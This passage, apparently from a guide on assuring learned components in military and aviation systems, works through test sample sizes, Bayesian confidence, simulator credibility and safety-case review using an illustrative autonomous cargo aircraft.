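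Simple checks can still limit the harm. A weapon's software could block an engagement outside an agreed area, near a listed hospital or when the image is too poor. These checks restrict where a mistake can happen, but they cannot detect that the classifier has mislabelled a civilian truck inside the agreed area.

The fallback is also a problem. Holding fire is usually safest for people the weapon might hit by mistake, but if the system is defending a ship against a missile, the crew may die if it holds fire. ASTM allows a human to perform the recovery function, which works only if that person has time to decide and information the classifier did not have. An operator looking at the same blurred infrared image may make the same mistake.

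Where no simple monitor exists, a developer can compare several sensors with a prediction of what each should detect. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have 90% precision (the share of detections that are correct) and 90% recall (the share of real objects detected), a majority vote raises both to 99.1%. The calculation fails if the sensors share a gap in their training data. If none of them was trained on images of an ambulance that looks like an army truck, all five may vote that it is an army truck.

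## How much test evidence is enough

The safety argument for the cargo aircraft depends on two rates. The learned component may give a misleading estimate in 1 of 1,000 landings, and the monitor may miss 1 in 1,000 of those estimates. These rates, like all the aircraft's other figures, are illustrative. The developer has to support both with evidence, and a short calculation gives the number of trials each one needs.

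### Counting landings without a failure

A frozen network can have a probability of failure even though it always gives the same output for the same image. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody can predict which images the network will receive in flight, and some will make it fail.

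If each landing has the same probability of failure, *p*, and the landings are independent, the chance of *n* landings with no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses *n* so that a component failing at exactly the limit would be unlikely to get through. For a confidence level *C*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Limit to support | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
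|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2.3 million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free landings needed to support a claimed failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. A fleet that makes 10,000 landings a year would complete the 2,995 needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000 in under four months, but would take 300 years to complete the 3 million needed for 1 in a million. The developer can collect the 2,995 landings before the aircraft enters service by running the network during approaches that a pilot controls.

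A failure-free test result at 95% confidence means that, if the true failure rate were worse than the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition of classical confidence, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the component meets its limit.

The test also often rejects good components. One that fails in 1 of 3,000 landings is three times better than the limit, but has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 74%. A developer who expects an occasional failure can plan a longer test of about 4,740 landings that allows one. The component that fails in 1 of 10,000 landings would then pass 92% of the time. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300 landings.

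The developer has to choose the test plan before the test starts. Suppose a team plans 2,995 landings, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 landings, treating that as the original plan. A component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and the probability that it passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Testing the monitor

The monitor has the same numerical limit as the component, but each of its trials needs a misleading estimate. The developer therefore needs 2,995 misleading estimates, and the monitor must catch every one. If they occur naturally once per 1,000 landings, collecting them would take about 3 million landings, as many as testing the target for the whole aircraft directly. Dividing the target therefore saves testing only if the developer can produce misleading estimates artificially. Natural testing takes even longer with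 a better component. If the component misleads in only 1 of 10,000 landings, testing the monitor would take about 30 million landings.

Testers therefore inject faults, and the result depends on which faults they choose. Suppose that 80% of real misleading estimates are sudden jumps and 20% are slow drifts, and that the monitor catches every jump but only half the drifts. It would pass a test of 2,995 jumps and then miss 1 in 10 real errors. To get a realistic mixture, the developer can start with errors recorded during development and trials. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest using known incidents.

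The result also depends on where the tester injects the fault. Adding 20 metres to the network's output leaves the monitor's sensors untouched, so the tester is assuming that the monitor is independent of the network, which is what the developer is trying to establish. Tilting the shared heading sensor by one degree would disturb both the network's position and the monitor's, as it would in flight, and could reveal that the monitor detects no disagreement between them.

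The monitor's decisions are also hard to judge in real flights. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that an intervention changes the outcome that would have shown whether it was necessary. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the driver does not learn whether it would have crashed. The tester has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from data recorded before the intervention, using a model that may be wrong. For the cargo aircraft, a survey can measure how far out the estimate was, but the tester needs a simulation to work out where the aircraft would have touched down.

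The developer can also analyse the monitor instead of relying entirely on tests. Because the monitor is a small conventional program, engineers may be able to prove that it triggers a climb-away within two seconds whenever the two positions differ by more than the threshold. They would still need evidence that the positions will differ when the network is wrong.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions match those in service, and that the system does not change. Real test programmes often break all three assumptions.

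#### Independent trials

Landings on the same afternoon share conditions such as sunlight, a wet runway or a smear on the lens, so they can succeed or fail together. Suppose the developer flies 50 landings a day for 60 days, 3,000 in total. If all the landings on a given day would have the same outcome, the developer has only 60 independent trials, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. Real landings fall between complete dependence and complete independence. Spreading them over more days, airfields and aircraft makes each one more informative.

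Small departures from independence between tests can significantly affect the result, according to work reviewed by Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that when an assessor allows for possible dependence and makes the most cautious assumptions, confidence rises with failure-free testing, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This may be because a very long run of successes can come from a reliable system or from a mediocre one whose results tend to repeat, and the most cautious assessor may come to favour the second possibility. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this effect can make testing futile when the other evidence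 is weak.

#### Conditions that match service

A system's failure rate depends on the environment in which it operates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) required test cases to be statistically representative of operational use, and knew of no way to convert a test result from one environment to another.

Suppose the component gives misleading output in 1 of 10,000 landings by day and 1 of 100 at dusk. If only 2% of test landings are at dusk, it has about a 40% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a failure. If 20% of landings in service are at dusk, its failure rate in service is about 1 in 480, about twice the limit of 1 in 1,000. Testing against a separate limit for dusk would expose the problem, but each additional condition with the same limit needs another 2,995 landings.

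This requirement can conflict with JSP 936, which requires verification data on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. A set of images with extra snow and fog helps to find weaknesses, but it is not a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in service. The developer must either use separate tests to estimate the failure rate and to examine difficult cases, or weight each result by how often its conditions occur.

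#### A frozen system

If the network fails on landing 2,000 and the team retrains it, the earlier landings tested a different network. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it might do. The simplest approach is to restart the count of landings at zero. To keep some of the old evidence, the team has to show what the change could have affected.

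Testing several versions causes a similar problem, even when each network is frozen during its own test. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests ten such versions and submits the first to pass, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. The assessor should therefore ask for a record of every test, including abandoned ones.

### Rates too low to test

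Testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates that civil aviation requires for catastrophic failures. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion flight hours at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

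Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by predicting future reliability from failure-free operation. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a probability of *t* / (*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The requirement is not excessive, because even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

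Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, as Littlewood and Strigini show with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Frequent faults appear early, and the rare ones take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six experimental programs to the failure rates needed for critical flight software. Even if the trend held, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

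The limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the claim, the confidence required, the system and how much testing the developer can afford. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject some readers' view that these papers set a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. For the cargo aircraft, flight tests could show that the component meets its limit, but not that the whole aircraft meets its target.

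Littlewood and Strigini also argue that uncertainty about design faults exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, so they disagree with engineers who want to stop putting numbers on these faults. They point out that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and so reject the common argument that certification by good practice must be right because nobody can demonstrate the required rate. Their position seems better, provided the assurance case shows a wide margin of doubt around any precise-looking figure.

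The legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable gives British projects another reason to quantify reliability where possible. Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require reliability figures because producing them is sometimes impractical. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss an opportunity to reduce risk.

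### Adding what the developer already knows

Unlike the sample-size formula, Bayesian methods take account of evidence from development. They do this by starting with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updating it with test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Choosing the prior's shape for mathematical convenience can introduce unjustified assumptions.

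Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor gives a probability, *θ*, that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering goal, *ε*, which is stricter than the limit *p*. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the claim the least support. After *n* trials without failure, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

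*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst case is a world with only two kinds of component, one exactly at the goal and the other just beyond the limit. These are the hardest to tell apart by testing. Suppose the runway finder has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and its developers aimed for 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives these numbers of failure-free landings for 95% confidence:

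| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Landings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The classical method needs 2,995 tests, so the conservative method saves testing only if prior confidence is above about 56%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method required 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method required 69 million if there was 90% prior confidence that the cars met a goal 100 times stricter, and 476 million if there was only 10%.

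#### Where the prior comes from

Most of the saving depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved to be as good as intended. That history hardly exists for networks that land aircraft. For an observer who knows only that all *n* earlier projects succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). To reach 90% on track record alone, the developer would need eight earlier networks that had all met an equally strict goal. The projects would also have to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini ask whether even an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system are similar enough.

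The developer might more easily justify a strong prior for the monitor, because engineers have long experience with small conventional programs. In either case, testing under this method can never support a limit stricter than the engineering goal. If the developer has reason to believe only that the component achieves 1 in 10,000, no number of landings without a failure will support a limit of 1 in 1,000,000.

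#### What one failure does

A single failure can remove the advantage of the prior. Suppose the assessor also accepts that no runway finder could fail less often than once in 1,000,000 landings. With 90% prior confidence, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires about 7,660 landings if there is one failure, compared with 830 if there are none. After a failure, the most cautious prior is one in which a good component almost never fails, so that failure alone is strong evidence that this component is bad.

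For a monitor, the type of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad compare records that distinguish misses from false alarms with records that only count errors. In one of their examples, an assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error. After one error, confidence can recover with more failure-free operation if the record only counts errors, but if the record also shows the type of error, confidence falls to zero and no amount of further operation restores it.

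This happens because the detailed record leaves open the possibility that a good monitor makes only misses. If so, a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. The less detailed record therefore supports a stronger claim only because it omits information, which Salako and Muhammad call dangerously optimistic. The cargo aircraft's developer should log every miss and false alarm separately, with the sensor data needed to check the label.

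The same family of methods can apply some evidence from old operating conditions to new ones, but with diminishing returns. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free runs in the old conditions raise confidence in the new ones only from 84% to 90%.

### What makes a simulator credible

Simulation can provide more test landings than flight tests can. If each landing takes a minute to simulate, 100 computers could run 3 million in three weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but they say the results are then open to doubt about the test equipment and the method for judging whether an answer is correct. For example, if the scoring program measured each estimate against the wrong end of the runway, all 3 million results would be worthless.

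A simulator can also omit a cause of failure. Suppose reflections from a particular kind of wet surface mislead the network in 1 of 5,000 real landings, and the simulator does not reproduce them. The developer might simulate 3 million landings without a failure and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, when it is 200 times higher than that. To have a 95% chance of meeting the reflection at least once, the developer would have to fly about 15,000 real landings. To claim a much lower failure rate from simulation than flight tests support, the developer must therefore also argue, from physics and from knowledge of the network, that the simulator omits nothing important.

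To make that argument, the developer can recreate recorded approaches in the simulator, with the same flight path, sun and weather, and compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images. Matching errors matter more than matching appearance, and the simulator has to reproduce large errors as well as small ones. If the network was 20 metres out on a real approach and 1 metre out on the simulated copy, the simulator is missing the cause of the error.

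The developer should reserve some recorded approaches for this check and not use them to tune the simulator. The result applies only to the conditions in those recordings, so a simulator that performs well in rain still needs checking in snow. The developer should repeat the comparison after any change to how the simulator draws images.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using several simulators of different fidelity and concentrating real trials on whatever the simulators handle badly. A purely virtual test can leave out vibration, temperature changes and the effects of water on equipment. But testers can record everything that happens in a simulator, so they can trace a fault more easily than in flight.

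Testers can also make rare conditions more common and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If low sun occurs 100 times more often in the simulator than in service, each failure in low sun counts as one hundredth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the computing needed, but an error in the assumed frequency of low sun causes an error in the estimated failure rate.

### Coverage, proof and deliberate attack

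#### Data coverage

A coverage measure shows which parts of the ODD the developer has tested, so it can reveal, for example, that the test set contains no landings in snow at dusk. It does not give a failure rate. If the developer divides the ODD into a million boxes and tests one image in each, a success in one box shows, with 95% confidence, only that the component fails in that box less than 95% of the time.

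To say more, the developer has to argue that results in one box apply to its neighbours. Engineers can often do this for a bridge, because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this kind of continuity. A small change to an image can sometimes change a network's estimate a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing stability with small disturbances such as added noise. If the estimates stayed stable, it would be more reasonable to treat neighbouring boxes alike.

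#### Formal verification

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those no tester would think to try. For the runway finder, engineers might prove that changing every pixel in a particular image by up to 2% cannot move the estimate by more than a metre. They cannot prove that the network finds every snow-covered runway, because nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images that show one. The proof about small changes also would not show that the estimate was correct, because it could hold even if the network had mistaken a hangar for the runway.

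Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons to doubt any proof. The proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description of the system and its environment may not match reality. Better tools can reduce the first problem but not the second. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, which makes it hard to know how much to trust a proof.

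Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a proof of the monitor's logic is correct, and assumes the worst case if it is wrong, where the monitor misses every misleading estimate. The expected miss rate is then 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Tests with injected faults would help to rule out such a bad monitor, so the proof and the tests are more useful together than either is alone.

#### Adversarial testing

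Adversarial testers look for inputs that cause a failure, by hand or with a program that repeatedly alters an image to increase the error. One such input proves that a weakness exists but does not show how often it would appear in normal service. The developer should therefore keep these attempts out of the count of 2,995 landings.

The order of the work also affects how much testing is needed. If an attack succeeds after the count is complete, the developer may have to retrain the network and start counting again. It is better to audit coverage and search for attacks first, correct any problems found, freeze the network, and only then begin the landings that will support the failure rate.

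### Decision aids built on language models

Language-model decision aids can violate all three assumptions behind the sample-size formula. If the cargo operator adds the planning assistant, the supplier may update the model, earlier conversations can influence later answers, and planners may ask questions the tests didn't cover. The assistant may also give different answers to the same question. Evaluators must also agree on what counts as a failure before they start counting failures.

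In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, jointly asked companies to propose an evaluation system for military AI. According to Peck, a correspondent for *Defense News*, the DIU wanted a common system that could test any supplier's model without favouring particular suppliers or designs. The system would assess new models as they came out, using benchmarks for particular missions.

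The most demanding part of the DIU's request was to find out whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The system would have to compare all three on the same work and let human experts assess workload, usability and mission performance. A benchmark score for the model would not show whether planners rejected its good suggestions, which could make the team do worse than the model alone, or accepted its bad ones, which could make the team do worse than planners alone.

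The DIU also asked for reproducible tests under operational stress and with degraded networks, and for automated attacks using adversarial prompts. It wanted results that decision-makers could understand and act on, including a statement of what counts as a good score. For the planning assistant, a good score might be defined by a limit on the share of plans that leave an aircraft without enough fuel to reach another airfield. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, evaluators would still need 2,995 independent plans without such an error.

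Comparing people working alone with human-AI teams also takes many tests. Suppose planners working alone produce a sound plan 90% of the time, and the developer hopes the assistant will raise this to 95%. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a trial needs about 435 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Adding a third group to test the model alone would bring the total to about 1,300 plans. Planners remember scenarios they have seen, so someone who has solved one alone cannot fairly test the assistant on it. If a few planners produce most of the plans, the results will also depend on those individuals, and the evaluators will have less independent evidence than they would from the same number of plans spread across many planners.

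## Reviewing the argument

The independent assessor of the cargo aircraft now has an argument to read, supported by test reports, audits and an analysis of the monitor. Real safety cases can be hard to review because of their length alone. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. An assessor who starts at page one may spend most of the available time working out what the argument is, and end up commenting on its layout.

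The GSN standard has a four-stage review that should help to prevent this. Reviewers make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure, then check that it is clear and complete enough to judge, and only then criticise it. Each stage takes more knowledge of the system than the last. The procedure here keeps roughly that order but gives evidence and omissions steps of their own:

1. Check the scope and the top claim.
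2. Check that each step follows.
3. Check that the evidence is genuine and applies to this version.
4. Look for what is missing.
5. Try to refute the case.

Working in this order saves reviewers from auditing 2,995 test landings for an aircraft that nobody intends to fly. All figures for the cargo aircraft in this section are illustrative.

### Scope and top claim

The top claim should match what the developer wants the approving authority to permit. The conclusion of the monitor argument is that a misleading estimate will put the aircraft off the runway in no more than 1 of 1,000,000 landings. If the developer is asking for permission to land beside parked trucks, this is too narrow, because a burst tyre can also send the aircraft into a truck.

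Before reading further, the assessor can list the aircraft and software version, the runways and weather in the operational design domain, the hazards and the fleet size that the case covers, and compare the list with the request for approval. Mismatches are easy to miss when a developer writes a case for trials and later reuses it for service. The argument may still rely on conditions from the trials, such as a safety pilot or an empty airfield.

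### Whether each step follows

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes iTest, Holloway and Wasson's method for examining an argument one step at a time. The reviewer asks whether the step is properly written, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether accepting its conclusion is justified.

To test the reasoning, the assessor can assume that every premise is true and try to describe a situation in which the conclusion is false. Suppose the case contains this step:

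- Premise: the flight controls reject any estimate that jumps more than 30 metres between images.
- Conclusion: the aircraft never follows an error of more than 30 metres.

The premise can be true while the conclusion is false, because ten successive 5-metre shifts in the same direction add up to 50 metres. The step needs either another premise, such as a limit on total drift, or a weaker conclusion.

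The assessor should also look for circular reasoning, which can be hard to see when the claims that depend on each other are in different documents. One report may say that the simulator is realistic because the network performs well in it, as expected, while another says that the network performs well because it passed its tests in the simulator.

Checking every step of a 200-step argument would take 50 hours at 15 minutes per step. An assessor who does not have that much time should begin with the steps on which the whole target depends, and with the side claims that justify the CAE blocks.

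### Whether the evidence is genuine and current

The assessor has to compare each result with the claim directly above it, then check that the tests used the system that will fly. For a learned component, the developer can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if even one weight is altered. The assessor can compare the hash in the test report with that of the installed network. The assessor also has to check that the camera, lens, onboard processor and image-cropping code are the same as those tested.

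A developer may want to rely on data from an earlier version of a system or from another country's approval. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, allows a reasoned argument for doing so, but says the contractor should show that the old data apply to the updated system.

The assessor should also recalculate some results from the raw images and survey data. A small random sample can reveal a common fault. If 1 record in 20 is wrong, checking 59 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, the assessor needs to check 299 for the same chance.

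### What is missing

Reviewers tend to judge what is in front of them, so it helps to make a list of what the case should contain before looking at the contents page. ASEMS gives a minimum. Among other things, a safety case should provide evidence that:

- the system meets its safety requirements, or that something adequately mitigates each failure to meet them
- the requirements match the system as the developer actually built it
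- the detailed requirements are sufficient to meet the broader ones from which they came
- the people in key roles were competent
- the project has complied with the law, standards, policy and its contract.

This list applies to any kind of equipment and does not include training data. An assessor of a learned component has to add the origin of the data, the labels, the separation between training and test images, and the record of every model the team tested.

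Assessors can also find gaps by imagining an accident and working backwards. They suppose, for example, that the aircraft has hit the fuel truck after dark in light rain, then look in the case for the hazard, the requirement that should have prevented the accident, the test of that requirement and the result. If the requirement has no test, the case has a gap.

Evidence that ought to exist can also be missing. If a neural network was trained over two years and the evidence includes no failed tests or abandoned models, the assessor should ask why.

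### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The last step is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its support. Developers who have spent years on a system tend to notice evidence that it works. This confirmation bias has contributed to serious accidents, and its best-known British example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. If the developer claims that the network stays within its limit in rain, flight records in which it broke the limit on 5 of 200 rainy approaches would rebut the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. If the receiver that recorded the aircraft's true position on those approaches had been drifting by 10 metres, nobody would know how accurate the network was in rain.

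To answer the rebutting defeater, the developer has to show that the flight records are wrong, improve the network, or narrow the claim. For the undercutting defeater, the developer needs better evidence, which may turn out to support the original claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters for their templates at two workshops in 2020, with experts from inside and outside the consultancy. Their tables cover requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, learned sensors and later changes, and an assessor can use them as prompts. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, to find doubts that a list would miss.

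#### One defeater from start to finish

According to one entry in the requirements table, requirements may be difficult to trace to a learned component. For the cargo aircraft, the review might go like this.

The developer claims that the runway finder's requirements are well-defined, and cites the minutes of a requirements review. One requirement is that the network must locate the runway correctly when a wet taxiway lies beside it in low sun. An assessor can trace this requirement, like any other on the network, to images and tests but not to particular weights. The missing link to the weights is an undercutting defeater, because the network may still handle wet taxiways well.

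The assessor attaches the defeater to the claim in the diagram. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a reason to believe that the list of doubts is good enough, such as a review by competent people. Someone could then doubt the reviewers' competence, and so on without end, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against adding more layers than the problem deserves.

The developer responds in two ways that the Dstl templates suggest. It traces more tests to the requirement, flying 300 approaches beside wet taxiways at several airfields without breaking the limit. It also rewrites the requirement to state when the network can be relied on, in this example when the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon. It promises to repeat the tests after any change to the network.

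The assessor can now replace the defeater with an ordinary claim that testing compensates for the missing link between this requirement and the weights. The 300 approaches and the revised requirement support this claim. They reduce the doubt but don't remove it. At 95% confidence, 300 approaches without a failure show only that the failure rate in that condition is below about 1 in 100 approaches, and the weights are still unreadable. The aircraft also has a new restriction on low sun, which the developer has to report to the operator and the person who accepts the risk.

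#### When to stop

Nobody can prove that a list of defeaters is complete. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that this makes the method harder to manage than established failure analyses, which have rules for when to stop.

Two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all the defeaters, so the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious ones.

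### Do the test landings represent the ODD?

The developer's failure rate estimate depends on the claim that the 2,995 test landings represent the ODD. The evidence for this claim is a coverage audit, which lists the number of landings in each kind of light and weather.

The assessor first examines the word "represent". The tests can support a failure rate only if they include each condition in the proportion expected in service. The developer therefore rewrites the claim to say this and adds a forecast of conditions at the bases the aircraft will supply.

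Next, the assessor checks whether the audit supports the new claim. The audit counts 150 landings in snow and about 600 at dusk. If snow were equally likely at any time of day, about 30 landings would have been in snow at dusk, but the raw data contain none because the crews stopped flying early on snowy days. An audit that counts each condition separately cannot establish that the tests cover combinations of conditions.

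The version check also showed that the camera supplier changed the lens coating after the first 1,000 landings. Unless the developer can show that the coating makes no difference, only the 1,995 landings after the change count, and they support a limit of about 1 in 670 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The assessor then asks what the log leaves out. It contains only completed landings. The test crew cancelled another 40 because of low cloud, although the cloud was within the limits of the ODD. The cancelled landings would probably have been harder than average, and the operator will expect the aircraft to attempt landings like them.

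Finally, the assessor tries to refute the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues list two relevant doubts about learned sensors: trials may miss critical situations, and the data may not represent the real world. The assessor finds a rebutting defeater in the bases' weather records, which show snow on 10% of days when the aircraft would fly, twice the share in the tests. The assessor also finds an undercutting defeater in the audit, which took its weather labels from hourly airfield reports. A landing labelled "clear" may therefore have happened in a snow shower that began after the last report.

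The developer can deal with most of this through ordinary work. It can relabel the images by what they show, fly the low-cloud approaches and more landings in snow, and replace the 1,000 landings made with the old lens. Snow at dusk is harder, because even 30 landings without a failure would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 1 in 10. If 1% of landings in service are in snow at dusk, failures in that condition alone could account for almost the whole limit of 1 in 1,000.

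The developer therefore removes snow at dusk from the ODD. This answers the defeater only if the restriction works. ASEMS asks how a project will communicate and enforce such a limit, whether the limit creates new hazards and whether several limits might interact. After a late departure in winter, the cargo aircraft could now arrive over a snowy base at dusk without permission to land, so it must carry enough fuel to go elsewhere.

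### Assurance 2.0

A review usually ends with some doubts still open, and the assessor needs a way to decide whether the case is acceptable anyway. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, provides one. Diemert and colleagues summarise it as three perspectives on the same case:

- **Positive:** the argument has to be sound. Reviewers can then use subjective probabilities to measure how strongly the evidence supports it.
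- **Negative:** the analyst looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The argument counts as valid if every defeater has been answered.
- **Residual:** someone has to accept any defeaters that remain before the case is complete.

In this scheme, reviewers assess the reasoning before the probabilities, so a high probability should not make up for a step that does not follow. The residual category is likely to be the weak point, because a developer under pressure could classify an awkward defeater as residual instead of answering it.

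An assessor can test each residual doubt by asking what would happen if it were justified. If the remaining doubt about the low-sun restriction is justified and the network misleads twice as often near wet taxiways, which account for 1% of landings, the overall rate would rise by about 1%. An approving authority might reasonably accept that. But if the doubt is about whether the network and the monitor share a heading sensor, the developer should have to resolve it before asking for approval, because even a rare shared cause could put the accident rate far above the target.

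### The Ministry of Defence's maturity tool

The Ministry of Defence also has a standard way to look for gaps. ASEMS makes a Safety Case Maturity Tool compulsory for assessing the safety case reports of platforms and large complex systems. The cargo aircraft would presumably count as a platform.

The tool compares the report with a generic "ideal" safety case, which the ministry developed from best practice in several fields. The ideal case's terms may need translating for a specific field, such as aviation. The completed assessment goes to QSEP, a safety team in the ministry's equipment organisation, which keeps a dashboard of results. Delivery teams, who manage each project, use the comparison to identify gaps and choose controls for them. They do not have to rewrite an existing case to fit the ideal structure.

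The ministry keeps the tool and its framework on an internal site, so a supplier should ask the delivery team what the grades are and what each one requires before submitting the report. A good grade should mean that few parts of the ideal case are missing. It does not mean that the aircraft is safe, since a case can have every expected part and still contain the faulty step about 30-metre jumps.

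### Whether to put a number on confidence

An approving authority might want a single figure for how far to trust the case. This would be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a reviewer thinks a claim is true. The 95% in the test calculations is not such a figure, because it describes the test itself.

Suppose the top claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they may be dependent, the reviewer can conclude only that the probability is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two subclaims are ever false together, because the ten 5% chances of error then add up, and 95% if the subclaims are always all true or all false.

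If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of ten subclaims, and the top claim requires all ten to be true, confidence in the top claim could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With twenty subclaims, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim with ten subclaims, the reviewer would have to be 99.5% sure of each.

Simple multiplication also penalises developers who spell out their reasoning, even though doing so makes a case easier to check. A developer who treats a piece of reasoning as one step, with 95% confidence, gets a score of 95%. If another developer splits the same reasoning into three steps, with 95% confidence in each, the product is 86%.

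#### The proposed calculations

Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, based on Bayesian networks and on other mathematical theories of uncertain belief. In most of them, experts assign numbers to the elements at the bottom of the argument and to its links, and these are used to calculate a result for the top claim. The number of inputs can be large. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 elements, and a method that needs four numbers for each element at the bottom and three for each one above. To apply that method to the case, experts would have to supply between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

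Graydon and Holloway tested several published methods by trying to reproduce each method's worked examples. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had little success or got implausible results, and concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. This criticism is damaging because a method should be at its clearest in its worked examples.

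In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) try to give every element and link in a diagram a defined mathematical meaning, so that the same argument always produces the same confidence calculation. They do not reply directly to Graydon and Holloway.

They use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against, and the usual starting weight of 2:

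belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For each link in the argument, a reviewer gives two opinions about the conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. The reviewer therefore has to assess the quality of the reasoning as well as the evidence. Separate rules cover claims that must all be true, alternatives where one is enough, and several sources that support the same claim.

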